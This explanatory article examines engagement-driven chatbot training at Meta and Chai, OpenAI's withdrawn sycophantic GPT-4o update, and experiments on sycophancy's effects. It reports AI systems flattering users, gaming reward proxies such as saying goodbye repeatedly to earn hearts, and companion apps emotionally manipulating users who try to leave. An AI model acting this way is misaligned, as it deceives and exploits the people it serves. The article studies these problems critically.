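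Meta wanted more engagement but had no formula for adjusting a model's weights to make more users return. The researchers therefore trained reward models as proxies for engagement, used them to improve the chatbot, and tested the result on real users. They then used conversations with each new version to develop the next.

A cycle begins with sampling conversations. Software removes those that fail privacy and safety checks, discards near-duplicates, and balances the rest. At least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, and no more than 3% may come from any single character. The sampler also tracks language, the user's purpose and conversation length, partly to balance first impressions against retaining the heaviest users.

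Paid annotators then read a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible next replies, and pick the more engaging one. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies. In a separate task they mildly provoke a character to see whether it stays in role.

Annotators' choices train the preference model, which supplies the main reward. The model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the same curve that Facebook's model used for likes. If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is 73%. Even paid annotators sometimes disagree about which reply is more engaging. In one experiment with three annotators per pair, the model agreed with about 71% of choices when all three had picked the same reply, but with about 60% of a single annotator's choices.

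Meta accounted for users' responses through a second set of models, which predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or send written feedback. Meta ended up using only two of these predictions, continuing and thumbs-up, and only as supplementary scores.

The next step is rejection sampling. For each sampled conversation, a model writes several replies, the reward models rank them, and the best one enters the training set if it scores above a threshold. Meta then trains the chatbot to imitate these replies, which changes its weights. Chai's 2023 system instead selected the best reply each time a user sent a message. A short further round of training on pairs of better and worse replies addresses problems with safety and style in Meta's chatbot.

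The last stage of training is reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for moving too far from a reference model. The chatbot gets a fixed, unfinished conversation and writes several possible next replies. Each score covers one reply and nothing that comes after it.

Meta's training scores single replies, so it doesn't directly reward a chatbot for slowly making people dependent. But Meta also A/B tests promising versions and training methods on a week of real use, and prefers those that people use more. A chatbot habit that only increases use on day five would not be rewarded during training, but it could still help a version win its test.

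### Why fresh conversations mattered

Meta compared two training runs that started from the same model, one using conversations with the latest version and the other using conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on the newer conversations scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth and 1.6% higher on engagement breadth, the two measures Meta uses for its releases. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the newer conversations being closer to what the current model writes.

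The preference models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on annotations up to mid-October 2024 matched 72% of annotators' choices in the October batch but only 56% in November's. For the November choices that annotators made while chatting with a character themselves, it matched 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

These results don't show that users' tastes were changing. The November choices came from annotators, not users, and the annotators were comparing newer models' replies in newer conversations. Even if someone's tastes stayed the same, their choices would be hard to predict when all the options were new.

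### Breadth and depth

Breadth is average daily participation. Let Y be 1 if user i engages with the characters on day d and 0 if she doesn't. Averaging Y over the week gives each user a number between 0 and 1, and averaging those numbers over everybody in the group, including people who never open a chat, gives the breadth. Depth is the average number of messages sent during the week by people who sent at least one:

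depth = (total messages) / (number of people who sent any).

Suppose a group has four people. Over a week, one chats every day and sends 100 messages, another chats on three days and sends 20, and two never chat. Breadth is (1 + 3/7 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.36, and depth is 120/2, or 60.

Because depth excludes non-users, it can rise when casual users leave, as average viewing did on the video app. Breadth would then fall, so the two figures are much more informative together than separately.

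### Eight public releases

Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each release against the current version, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. The last two columns of this table show how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old version's (its win rate). One column covers users' conversations, and the other covers conversations from Meta's internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
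|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight releases gained on both breadth and depth. V8 gained on depth but slipped on breadth, and V12 did the opposite. For V10, V11, V13 and V14, the 95% confidence intervals for both measures lie entirely above zero. V11 and V14 gained substantially on both, so a loss of casual users is unlikely to explain their deeper use.

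Some of the gains have ordinary causes that don't require a change in what users want. V9 let users ask characters for pictures, which Nie and colleagues credit with a 1.7% rise in breadth, equal to V9's total gain. V10 let characters send them without being asked. Between V13 and V14, the share of replies in the user's own language rose from 58% to 92% for Spanish and from 45% to 90% for Hindi in Roman letters. Nie and colleagues don't link this to V14's record gain in breadth, but people who write in Hindi would presumably use a chatbot more if it stopped answering in English.

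Neither Meta nor Chai measured whether their users came to want different things or felt better or worse. Their evidence covers only the first step of the loop, in which the system adapts to users' behaviour. Meta feeds the resulting conversations into its next model, but neither company reports giving both groups the same version afterwards to see whether their behaviour still differed.

Seven days is also short. A new version may benefit from novelty, and a week gives people little time to tire of it. Nie and colleagues show that engagement with the product grew over the nine months after launch, but they say the models don't account for all of the growth.

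### How V12 failed

V12 should have been the best release, judging by the reward model's scores on users' conversations. It won 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor, but people who used it sent 2.9% fewer messages. The drop is statistically significant, though it could be very small (95% confidence interval about −5.6% to −0.2%).

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. A reward model is reliable only for replies like those it was trained on. If training pushes the chatbot hard enough towards high scores, the chatbot begins to produce replies unlike those, which the reward model overrates. V12's win rate of only 43.7% in comparisons on internal conversations had been a warning sign.

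Meta responded with a rule of thumb that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Nie and colleagues write that V13 to V15 kept to this, but they also report that V14 reached 68.1% on users' conversations and that V11, another success, reached 66.5%. The gap between the two verdicts, which was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, seems a better warning sign. Either rule could be wrong, since there is only one failure to learn from.

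V12 also shows that optimising harder doesn't necessarily increase engagement. The obstacle was that the reward model poorly predicted what people would respond to. A company that improves its reward models can optimise harder before it reaches the same limit.

### What a thumbs-up refers to

On a video app, thousands of people react to the same video, but only one user sees each of Theo's replies. She reads it in the middle of a conversation, and her thumbs-up may have little to do with its wording. Nie and colleagues found several ways in which these differences caused errors in the models that predict users' reactions.

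Users tended not to react to a clarifying question and instead gave a thumbs-up to the answer that followed. A model trained on these reactions scores long answers above questions, even though the question may have made the answer better.

Thumbs-up also clustered at the end of conversations, among thank-yous and good-nights, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. Earlier messages also affected the ratings. If Theo's user is in a good mood after sharing good news, almost any reply will get a good rating, so the model learned to score replies by the mood of the previous messages instead of by the replies themselves.

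The balance of positive and negative reactions also differed between uses, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures. A model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the kind of conversation, without assessing the reply. If its predictions were the main reward, a chatbot might raise its score by steering people towards the kinds of conversation that get more approval. This risk is an inference, since Meta decided against using these models directly in reinforcement learning.

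*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used user reactions directly to train versions of Meta AI, its general assistant. The researchers first trained a reward model to predict heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained versions of the assistant on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts.

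In an A/B test with at least a million messages per version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts, or 28 more per 100,000 messages. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, even though the product is an assistant. The tone became bubblier, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The assistant also said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye turn after turn while the user kept writing. It asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart when they end a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one, so the assistant had learned to prompt hearts by saying goodbye.

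Chai's continuation label would have pushed in the opposite direction, because it counts the last replies of every conversation as failures. A warm goodnight from Theo counts as a success if the company tracks hearts but as a failure if it tracks further messages, and neither signal records whether his user wanted to go to bed.

The rule for selecting training conversations can unintentionally skew a chatbot. Meta wanted its reinforcement learning to concentrate on conversations that the model handled badly, so it first selected those where the model's replies had the lowest average scores. But the preference model gave lower scores in long conversations, regardless of the quality of the reply. Role-play and romantic conversations tend to be long, so the rule overrepresented them fourfold. The researchers switched to conversations in which the model's candidate replies got widely differing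 scores, which is a better sign that some were good and others bad.

### Replies copy the conversation so far

A chatbot can also drift towards a style that its reward model can't detect. Meta tried to stop its characters from overusing emojis by deleting all emojis from each reply before the reward model scored it. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

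Nie and colleagues attribute this to the conversations the chatbot was trained on. A language model continues text in the style of what came before, so a history full of emojis makes more emojis likely, and training strengthened this tendency.

The experiment doesn't quite prove this. Deleting the emojis leaves the gushing tone that often goes with them, and if the reward model gave high scores to that tone, the chatbot could have learned to use emojis along with it. A second run with emojis removed from the conversation histories would have separated the two explanations. A related problem, the overuse of phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", provides some support. Meta removed these phrases from both the example replies and the practice conversations, and they became 60% less common in real use.

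Chai's blending experiment relied on the same imitation. Each of its three models saw the whole conversation, including replies that the other two had written. Lu and colleagues observed that a model picked up the others' traits this way, and they credit this for making the blend more engaging than any single model in it. They didn't measure this effect separately from the benefit of variety alone.

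This creates a small feedback loop within a companion chat. If Theo calls his user "sunshine" once and she answers warmly, both messages stay in the text the model uses to generate his next reply, which makes "sunshine" more likely to appear again. The model's weights stay the same, and the loop doesn't require any change in her tastes. The effect disappears when she starts a new conversation, unless the app has saved the nickname to Theo's memory.

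### One shared model and many histories

Facebook's equations kept a separate estimate for each user, and working recommenders do something similar. Facebook's recommender, which Han and colleagues cite, keeps enormous tables of learned numbers for the features of users and items. When the baker watches a bread clip to the end, her entry can change without changing the football fan's.

Meta's characters have no such table. Everyone in a test group uses the same model weights, so any adaptation to one person comes from the model's input text, which consists of general instructions, the character's description and the conversation so far.

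A recommender can amplify the baker's taste for bread and the football fan's taste for football at the same time, but training shared weights tends to move everybody's chatbot in whatever direction raises average engagement. If most users reward pet names, the chatbot Theo may start using them with a woman who never cared for them, which could create a new taste in her or annoy her.

A chatbot that uses the same weights for everyone can still treat people differently, because it can learn rules that depend on the conversation history, such as flirting with people who flirt. Williams and colleagues' chatbot targeted susceptible users in this way.

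People who talk more also have more influence on a shared model. If 100 of 1,000 users each send 200 messages a day and the rest each send 10, the heavy users write 69% of the messages. Training on an even sample of those messages would mostly teach the chatbot to please them. Meta's published list of sampling constraints includes a cap for each character but none for each user. The tastes of the heaviest users could therefore shape how the chatbot responds to newcomers before they have shown any preferences.

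Chai's plans would blur the distinction between shared weights and personal profiles. In a 2025 press release on the website of WFMJ, an Ohio television station, the company said it had begun letting its most active users train models, and that these got almost twice the engagement of its own models. It intended to eventually run each character on its own user-trained model. If only one person talked to a character, that character's model would in effect be a profile of that person.

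## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the effect of agreeable replies

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. OpenAI had trained the new model partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues had simulated.

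ChatGPT is a general assistant, but some people use it as a companion. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 2% to 24% of people use general chatbots for companionship, emotional support or personal advice.

### What changed in training

OpenAI gave a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a longer one on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains a model to imitate good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each reply. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

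The April update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement on its own, including new uses of feedback and memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a user with no savings wants to quit her job tomorrow. A cautious reply scores one point higher than an enthusiastic one on the main signal, but two points lower on the thumbs signal. The cautious reply wins by 0.4 points if thumbs make up a fifth of the total score, but loses by 0.2 if they make up two fifths. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but this example shows that a modest change in weighting can reverse which reply training favours, even if users' tastes stay the same.

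Ratings are still useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, as Meta found when its users gave many of them during goodbyes.

In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its second, OpenAI put more weight on the combination of changes in the update. It also said that stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they generally do.

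### Why the tests missed it

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

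Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April. The release finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes widespread criticism of the update. That criticism seems to conflict with the A/B test results. People may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it with repetition, or most users may have continued to like the model while a minority complained loudly. OpenAI's explanations contain no figures that would help decide between these possibilities.

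OpenAI said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some releases.

The company also planned to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", which should penalise flattery that people soon regret. But the problem that Carroll and colleagues identified applies here too. By the time users report whether they are satisfied, their preferences may have changed, partly because of the chatbot. For example, a user who has come to rely on constant reassurance could be very satisfied with it.

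### How often chatbots agree

The most detailed measurements of agreement come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They tested 11 models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 posts.

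A language model labelled the replies. The researchers then calculated the share that approved of the person's action among those that explicitly approved or disapproved, leaving out neutral and ambiguous replies.

On the requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases, where the forum's approval rate was zero, and approved of 47% of the potentially harmful actions. The study's headline figure is that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. If so, the models approved of about 87% of the actions in the requests for advice.

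In one of the Reddit posts, quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The version of GPT-4o tested in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) dated from November 2024, five months before the withdrawn update, so frequent agreement was already normal. The newest of the 11 models tested, GPT-5, came out in 2025, so the agreement rates may not apply to current models.

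### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel taken from the forum, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, everyone answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of an agreeable reply compared with a critical one.

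| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair things | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Repairing things meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. About 50% apologised or admitted fault after agreeable replies, compared with 75% after critical ones.

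The effects in the live chat, where people discussed their own quarrels, were at most about half the size of those in the first experiment. People know much more about a quarrel they have lived through than about one they have only read about in a paragraph, so the live chat is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

People also rated the agreeable replies as 9% to 15% better, and their trust in the chatbot was 6% to 9% higher in the first and third experiments. A warm tone didn't change their judgements of the quarrel. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

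These experiments compare praise with criticism, so they can't show how much of the difference each one caused. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues built a neutral chatbot by having a second model remove validating language from the first one's replies. In a study of 1,099 people, one agreeable conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but criticism may account for a good part of the effect they found.

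### Do people come to want more agreement?

If agreeable replies make people more likely to come back, they could lead companies to train more agreeable models. For example, Theo tells his user that her manager was unfair. She taps thumbs-up and returns the next evening, and the company trains its next model on both signals, so the new Theo agrees more readily. Cheng and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop, in which engagement measures and training both reinforce sycophancy.

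Their experiments test only the user's side of this loop, and only once. Minutes after the conversation, the participants stated an intention to return, but nobody checked whether they did. Nobody trained a new model on their reactions either.

The result is also consistent with people liking agreement as much after the conversation as before it, and preferring the chatbot that provides it. It would count as preference amplification only if people wanted agreement more after receiving it.

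Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to testing this in a three-week experiment. They assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. The chatbots kept no memory between conversations.

People usually preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the agreeable chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a one-time shift than one that grows with each conversation. Users of the agreeable chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of seven, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with others.

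Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by both chatbots, and this feeling grew faster with the agreeable one than with the neutral one. In this respect, at least, agreement didn't become less appealing over time. People's mood after a conversation and their certainty about their own views stayed level or fell slightly.

This is evidence for the second link of the loop, since random assignment means the chatbots caused the differences. But the chatbots didn't adapt to anyone. The researchers also paid participants a bonus for completing all 12 sessions, so the study can't show whether people with the agreeable chatbot would have come back more often by choice.

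### How a belief can grow within a chat

Agreement could also build up within a single conversation, without retraining. Several researchers have modelled this for beliefs, where one can use probability theory to calculate how much a reply should change someone's mind.

Suppose Theo's user is 60% sure that her manager wants to get rid of her. Her odds, the chance that she is right divided by the chance that she is wrong, are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she reasons perfectly, each reply changes them by this rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

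new odds = old odds × P(reply if she is right) / P(reply if she is wrong).

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, each fact supports the truth with probability 3/5 and the opposite with probability 2/5. A fact that supports her suspicion therefore multiplies her odds by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. If Theo offers such a fact in every reply and she assumes that he picks his facts impartially, her confidence rises quickly.

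| Supporting replies | Odds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 2 | 3.38 | 77% |
| 3 | 5.06 | 84% |
| 11 | 129.75 | 99% |

Suppose the manager is happy with her and Theo never states anything false. Before each reply, he has two true facts to choose from. An impartial chatbot would pick one at random, and that fact would support her suspicion 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot picks a supporting fact whenever it has one, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she keeps voicing the suspicion, 25 typical replies from the impartial chatbot lower her confidence in it from 60% to 16%, while 25 from the sycophantic one raise it to 96%, even though they are all true.

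In the full simulations, a user who is 60% confident in her suspicion voices it six times in ten and its opposite four times in ten, and the chatbot supports whichever view she has just expressed. Some users therefore become convinced of the truth and others of a falsehood.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invents facts at random. It misled users less often than one that invented facts to please them, so sycophancy adds to the harm done by false statements. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became certain of something false more often than with an impartial chatbot.

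The researchers take 50% to 70% as a rough estimate of how often real models are sycophantic, based on a test with mathematical and medical questions. But *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports that the models in this test gave up a correct answer to match a user's mistake in only about 15% of cases. The lower figure seems more relevant to the spread of false beliefs.

Knowing about sycophancy only partly protects users. Suppose the user thinks that half of Theo's replies would support her whatever the facts. A supporting reply now has a probability of 0.8 if she is right and 0.7 if she is wrong, so it raises her confidence that she is right from 60% to only 63%. In the simulations, informed users also learned from the conversation how sycophantic their chatbot was. Far fewer of them became certain of something false, and the most sycophantic chatbots did less damage than moderate ones because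 their sycophancy was easier to detect. Chatbots that selected true facts misled informed users more often than chatbots that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to notice.

### Testing the models on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a subtler chatbot, which produces examples as though the user's guess were true instead of looking for the most flattering fact. Suppose 100 people are each 60% sure of something. With the same probabilities as before, after one reply about 52 of them would be 69% sure and 48 would be 50% sure, so the average would still be 60%. As the conversations continue, individuals move towards certainty that their guess is right or that it is wrong, but the group's average belief gets no closer to the truth.

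They tested this on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all the numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot showed them another sequence that fitted the rule. Many people first guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2", and a sequence like 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm it. The figures below are for the third and final guess.

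| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had no instruction to please anyone, but its results were close to those of the chatbot designed to confirm people's guesses. When the researchers told it to praise people's thinking, 11.8% of participants found the rule, so praise didn't lower the success rate. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery. Because the puzzle took only about five minutes and participants had no personal stake in the answer, it tested the mechanism well but is a poor guide to how people reason about matters they care about, such as their managers.

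Dohnány and colleagues proposed that users and chatbots strengthen each other's beliefs, a process they call bidirectional belief amplification. A suspicious message makes the chatbot's reply more suspicious, which makes the user more suspicious. They simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played an employee whose colleagues hadn't invited her to lunch, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to openly encouraging paranoia. Another copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

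Paranoia in one message predicted paranoia in the next, with a coefficient of 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. If these are in rating points, an extra point in the user's message adds 0.45 points to the chatbot's reply, which in turn adds about 0.17 points to the user's next message. Each exchange would then pass on only part of the increase, so paranoia would keep rising only if the user and the chatbot also tended to keep their own earlier tone.

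The simulation involved no human participants, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. It shows that a language model can reproduce suspicion from earlier in a conversation, but not that people become ill this way. Two of the researchers, both psychiatrists, report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to another, because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. It also points out that, without systematic research, nobody knows what condition most people in the reported cases had.

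Models may become more sycophantic during long tasks. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* compares single replies with tasks in which a model repeatedly receives feedback and reconsiders its work. More capable models sometimes drifted further towards agreement over several turns.

### Wanting Theo and believing him

These models explain how a user could become surer that her manager is against her, but not why she would want to talk to Theo more. Under Bayes' theorem, a reply that she takes as evidence for her view always raises her confidence. No comparable rule exists for tastes, which can strengthen or weaken with repetition.

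Certainty may reduce the desire to talk. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. Those with the agreeable one felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough, and expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. Agreement could therefore end one conversation about the manager but make Theo the first choice for discussing the next problem.

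In the three-week experiment, the shift towards taking problems to the agreeable chatbot was associated with feeling understood, but people who used it were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one. People's preference for a chatbot can apparently change while their beliefs stay much the same.

Warnings may also affect the user's suspicion and her enjoyment of Theo's sympathy differently. If she learns that Theo would have agreed with her anyway, she has a good reason to trust her suspicion less, but no such reason to stop enjoying his sympathy. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people noticed a chatbot's sycophancy and became sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

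### Asking the chatbot to disagree

*An Echo Chamber of One* contrasts social media feeds, which have a largely one-way relationship with a person, with chatbot conversations, in which the person and the chatbot shape each other turn by turn. Feeds adapt to people too, but less precisely. If the baker watches a clip attacking the sugar tax, the app can find her another one, but it can't respond to her particular reason for opposing the tax, as a chatbot can. Batista and Griffiths make a similar distinction between search engines, which filter existing content, and language models, which produce new text on demand.

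The same flexibility lets a user tell the chatbot to argue against her and get a rebuttal of her exact argument within seconds, which no feed offers. In response to the April update, OpenAI planned to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

Many people may not use such controls to get more criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled agreeable, neutral and challenging chatbots. After only three turns with each, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, and the rest chose one of the other two. Those who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best, but they didn't rate its advice as more useful than the other participants did.

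Disagreement on request is also weak evidence. If Theo would argue against his user whether she was right or wrong, the two probabilities in the update rule are equal, and his disagreement is no evidence of whether she is right. His arguments may still contain something she can check. In the number puzzle, about twice as many people found the rule when they saw sequences chosen without regard to their guesses as when they saw sequences chosen to contradict those guesses.

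She might therefore learn more by pasting in her manager's email and asking what the email suggests, without mentioning her suspicion. She can easily do this in a new conversation with an assistant that stores nothing, but Theo's memory contains weeks of complaints about her manager, which may influence his answer however neutrally she asks.

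## When people stop: endless feeds and companions that answer goodbye

A company that trains for conversation length, as Chai did, counts every extra message as a success. But people often keep doing things they would rather stop. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare this to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host may decide that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping somebody would move it.

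### A model of scrolling too long

Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. The reflective self looks ahead, and the model treats its judgement as what the person really wants. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

Four quantities determine how this turns out:

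- v, the value of a clip to the reflective self while she still wants clips
- W, what she would gain by spending the same time on something else
- q, the span, which is the chance after each clip that she still wants more
- p, the moreishness, which is the chance that a clip hooks the impulsive self

A session has two phases. At first she wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) clips on average, and each clip gives her a net benefit of v − W. Then she has had enough, but she stays for as long as the clips keep hooking her. This lasts another p/(1 − p) clips on average, and each one costs her W. Altogether:

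clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If she expects the net benefit to be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9 for the baker, so she wants ten clips on average. The company then starts selecting clips that are harder to leave but no better.

| Moreishness (p) | Clips watched | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
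| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Viewing rises with each increase in p up to 0.9. At 0.95, a visit would leave the user worse off, so she gives up the app altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the most viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

The company could also have reached 19 clips by raising the span to about 0.947 and leaving moreishness at zero. Her net benefit would then be 19 instead of 1, but the company couldn't tell from session length alone which change it had made. If the more tempting clips are also more valuable, her benefit can rise for a while as moreishness increases, before it falls.

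This adds a fifth explanation for the bakers' longer viewing. The app's clips may have become harder to leave, while the bakers' tastes and the app's knowledge of them stayed the same. The model is purely theoretical. It holds preferences fixed and assumes that users know in advance how hard the app is to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies look at how many people use a product as well as how long they stay. Longer sessions among fewer users would point to moreishness. Meta's breadth and depth figures make roughly this check possible. Gains in both suggest that a chatbot does more than make leaving harder. But a seven-day test may end before people learn to avoid a chatbot that keeps them too long.

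### How often people say goodbye

Unlike people closing a video app, some chatbot users say goodbye before they leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched real conversations for 60 farewell phrases, including "gtg" and "ttyl". These phrases appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. They also appeared in 11.8% of 2,198 conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness, in which people chatted daily for a week.

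Most conversations therefore ended without a recognised farewell. The rate of recognised farewells was higher in longer conversations, exceeding 50% in some of the longest. Part of this increase may be an artefact of searching whole conversations, since longer ones have more places for a match.

### What the companion apps replied

The researchers audited six commercial apps to see how they respond to goodbyes. The paper's abstract calls these goodbyes "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a stock goodbye and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

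| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%. A companion app can evidently operate without these tactics, as Flourish does. Flourish focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, but one app isn't enough evidence that its purpose is the reason.

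Among the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and 21% implied that leaving would hurt the character. In 20%, the character pressed the user for an answer, and 16% hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, the character restrained the user, for example by "grabbing" their arm, and 3% ignored the goodbye. Some replies fell into more than one category.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether these replies come from training, developers' instructions or something else, and their paper includes no response from the companies. Chai's 2023 training method labelled the last replies of every conversation as failures, which should have made its chatbots more likely to try to keep users from leaving, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at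 random. Some of those characters may have been possessive by design, in which case their replies would be better evidence of what people enjoy in fiction than of a company's retention strategy.

### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. A pop-up then told them their required time was over and had them send a goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

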